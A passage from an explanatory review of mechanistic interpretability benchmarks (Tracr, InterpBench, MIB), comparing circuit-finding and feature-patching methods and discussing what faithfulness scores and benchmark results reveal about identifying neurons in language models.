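When neurons don't interact, noising and denoising give the same effect, so a compiled model can't be used to test which of the two is more reliable. In the earlier model whose output is three times the larger of two activations, noising either neuron alone has no effect. A method that ranks neurons by the effect of noising them could therefore have perfect recall on the compiled programs and a recall of 0 on this model.

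The count of 99 applies to the compiled programs, not to the transformers that Gupta and colleagues trained. But their training makes a model's answers match the program's in all four runs that define the interaction, so a model trained on a program without interaction probably has little interaction too, at least in its final answers.

### MIB: tasks, tracks and scores

MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, tests methods mainly on ordinary language models: GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe its tasks:

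| Task | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Name task | complete a sentence with the right one of two names |
| Arithmetic | add or subtract numbers of up to two digits |
| Multiple choice (MCQA) | pick the colour of an object that the prompt has just described |
| ARC | answer school science questions, easy or hard |
| RAVEL | name a city's country, continent or language |

MIB uses a model on a task only if the model's accuracy on that task is at least 75%. The benchmark has two tracks, and RAVEL is only in the second.

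In the circuit track, a method ranks the model's components or the connections between them. MIB keeps the top 0.1%, then larger shares up to 50%, and gives everything else its values from the other prompt. It summarises the resulting faithfulness curve by the area under it (CPR, higher is better) and the area between it and 1 (CMD, 0 is ideal).

In the causal variable track, the researcher names a variable that the model may compute and uses the method to look for it in a hidden vector. In the multiple-choice task, one such variable is the position of the right option. If that option is fourth in the base prompt and second in the source prompt, patching the position should make the model choose the base prompt's second option. The score is the percentage of cases in which the model gives the predicted answer.

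The "right answer" in the second track is therefore a predicted output, not a list of neurons. The first track has known circuits only for the InterpBench models it includes. Methods rank differently on these models than they do by faithfulness. Attribution patching with mean ablation had an AUROC of 0.78, while a version of integrated gradients that blends the two inputs had 0.71. On the name task in GPT-2, the integrated gradients method was far better, with a CMD of 0.03 compared with 0.29 for attribution patching.

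### Can faithfulness identify the better circuit?

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether the more faithful of two circuits is better. They took ten InterpBench circuits and four published circuits from language models, and made alternatives of equal size by swapping some components for others. They judged each alternative by how often it gave the full model's answer on new prompts when components outside the circuit took their values from other prompts.

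When the faithfulness test also used values from other prompts, it scored the worse of two circuits higher in 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs, depending on the task. Most of these errors were small. On 11 of the 14 tasks, the higher-scoring circuit in these pairs matched the full model's answer less often than the other circuit by an average of under 3 percentage points.

Zero ablation gave much worse results. On one InterpBench task, the altered circuit scored above the known one in 72% of comparisons, and in those cases it matched the full model's answer 61 percentage points less often on average. This may be partly because InterpBench components can supply constants.

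The problem also affects circuits that selection methods find. On the four language-model tasks, the circuit that was worse by Geng and colleagues' criterion scored better on faithfulness in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method. Their criterion still runs each circuit with everything else replaced, so it doesn't directly show which circuit the intact model uses. But the results do show that a small difference in faithfulness is a weak reason to prefer one circuit over another.

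### Results for circuits

In the 2025 shared task at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, researchers submitted new methods to be scored on private test data. Three teams entered the circuit track. On the name task, random rankings had a CMD of about 0.7, while the best existing methods scored 0.01 to 0.03, which left little room for improvement.

The new entries did well overall, but not on every model and task. One, which scores whole paths through the network, had a CMD on the name task of 0.02 in GPT-2 but 0.57 in Qwen. Another discards connections whose effect changes sign when the training prompts are resampled. In nine combinations of model and task, it matched or beat the best existing method in four and came within 0.03 of it in four more. It did worse in the ninth, multiple choice in Llama, where it scored 0.45 and standard methods scored 0.09 to 0.16.

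Arora and colleagues (2026) found that RelP was the best attribution method on MIB. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) report that a single untuned run of JuntaLearner had a better CMD on MIB's public test data than the circuits released for Matryoshka Attribution.

These results are mostly about attention heads, whole MLP blocks and the connections between them. MIB allows circuits made of individual neurons, but it defines a neuron as one coordinate of a component's output. In Arora and colleagues' experiments, circuits made of MLP output coordinates were much larger than circuits made of hidden neurons.

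### Neurons, autoencoder features and learned directions

The causal variable track compares selected coordinates of a hidden vector with other kinds of features. A learned mask, similar to De Cao and colleagues', selects either the coordinates or the features of a sparse autoencoder. The table averages the results that Arad and colleagues report for six variables in Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B:

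| What the experimenter patches | Average over layers | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Directions trained with DAS | 68% | 77% |
| Selected coordinates | 61% | 71% |
| Selected autoencoder features | 56% | 66% |
| The whole vector | 48% | 64% |

When results were averaged over layers, the coordinates did better than the autoencoder features in all 12 comparisons. At the best layer, the autoencoder features were ahead in three of the 12, by one percentage point each. Trained directions did better than coordinates in 11 of the 12 layer averages, as one might expect, since they can combine all the coordinates.

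This is good evidence that autoencoder features are not always better units than a model's own coordinates. It is weaker evidence about neurons, because the hidden vectors come from the residual stream or attention heads. The score also ignores how many coordinates the mask selects, so a high score doesn't show that a small set is enough.

A high score at the best layer can also mean little. For the variable that represents the answer itself, patching the whole vector scored 100% in both models, probably because a late layer already contains the answer. Selecting coordinates there cannot improve on that score.

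One team entered this track, with two extensions of DAS. Adding a simple nonlinear function raised Llama's average scores on the three city properties from 75% to 84%, 58% to 70%, and 63% to 72%. It did not help with carrying the one when adding numbers (53%, compared with 54% for DAS). Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible nonlinear method may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model.

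*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) helps with this problem by using a control with the same number of random directions as trained ones, in the same places. It also repeated one multiple-choice experiment three times and found a spread of ±0.9 percentage points, so a one-point difference between methods may be noise.

*From Directions to Regions* (2026) tests features that describe local regions of a model's activations instead of directions that apply everywhere. On MIB, these features consistently beat the other unsupervised ones and often came close to supervised methods. These results are on the validation data, so they can't be compared directly with the private test scores.

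Patching hidden neurons has worked well in a much smaller test. *PLOT* (2026) matches variables to neurons in a small network trained on hierarchical equality, a task that asks whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, either both equal or both unequal. Patching the selected neurons gave the predicted output in 99.3% of cases, compared with 99.7% for DAS. The test included cases where patching should change the output and cases where it should not. Here too, the known answer is the predicted output, not a set of neurons, so other neurons might have worked as well.

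### From a benchmark score to a new model

The tests differ in what they can say about single neurons:

| Test | What is known | Smallest unit |
|---|---|---|
| Tracr | the parts that carry out the program | hidden neurons, in principle |
| InterpBench | the circuit the model was trained to follow | heads, MLP blocks and their connections |
| MIB, circuit track | the full model's output | mostly heads, MLP blocks and their connections |
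| MIB, causal variable track | the predicted answer after patching | coordinates of a hidden vector |
| PLOT's equality task | the predicted answer after patching | hidden neurons |

Lindner and colleagues describe tests on compiled models as a minimum bar. A failure needs an explanation, such as the small gradients in InterpBench, before anyone relies on the method elsewhere. Passing shows that the method can find the right parts when there is one known mechanism and little interaction.

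A selection method's precision in such a test will not carry over to a large model, even if the method works equally well there. Suppose it selects 90% of the true neurons and 1% of the others. In the example with 8 true neurons out of 100, it selects about 7 true neurons and 1 false one, a precision of 0.89. If 200 of Llama 3.1 8B's 458,752 MLP neurons are true, it selects 180 of them along with about 4,600 false ones, and its precision falls to 0.04.

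A good MIB score is more relevant to a new language model than a good score on compiled models, especially if it comes from a similar model and task. It is a reason to try the method, but not evidence that the method selects the right neurons. Researchers can also check how closely the new model resembles the compiled ones by patching a sample of neurons in both the noising and denoising directions. If the two effects differ greatly, a high score on compiled models is weak evidence that the method will work on the new model.
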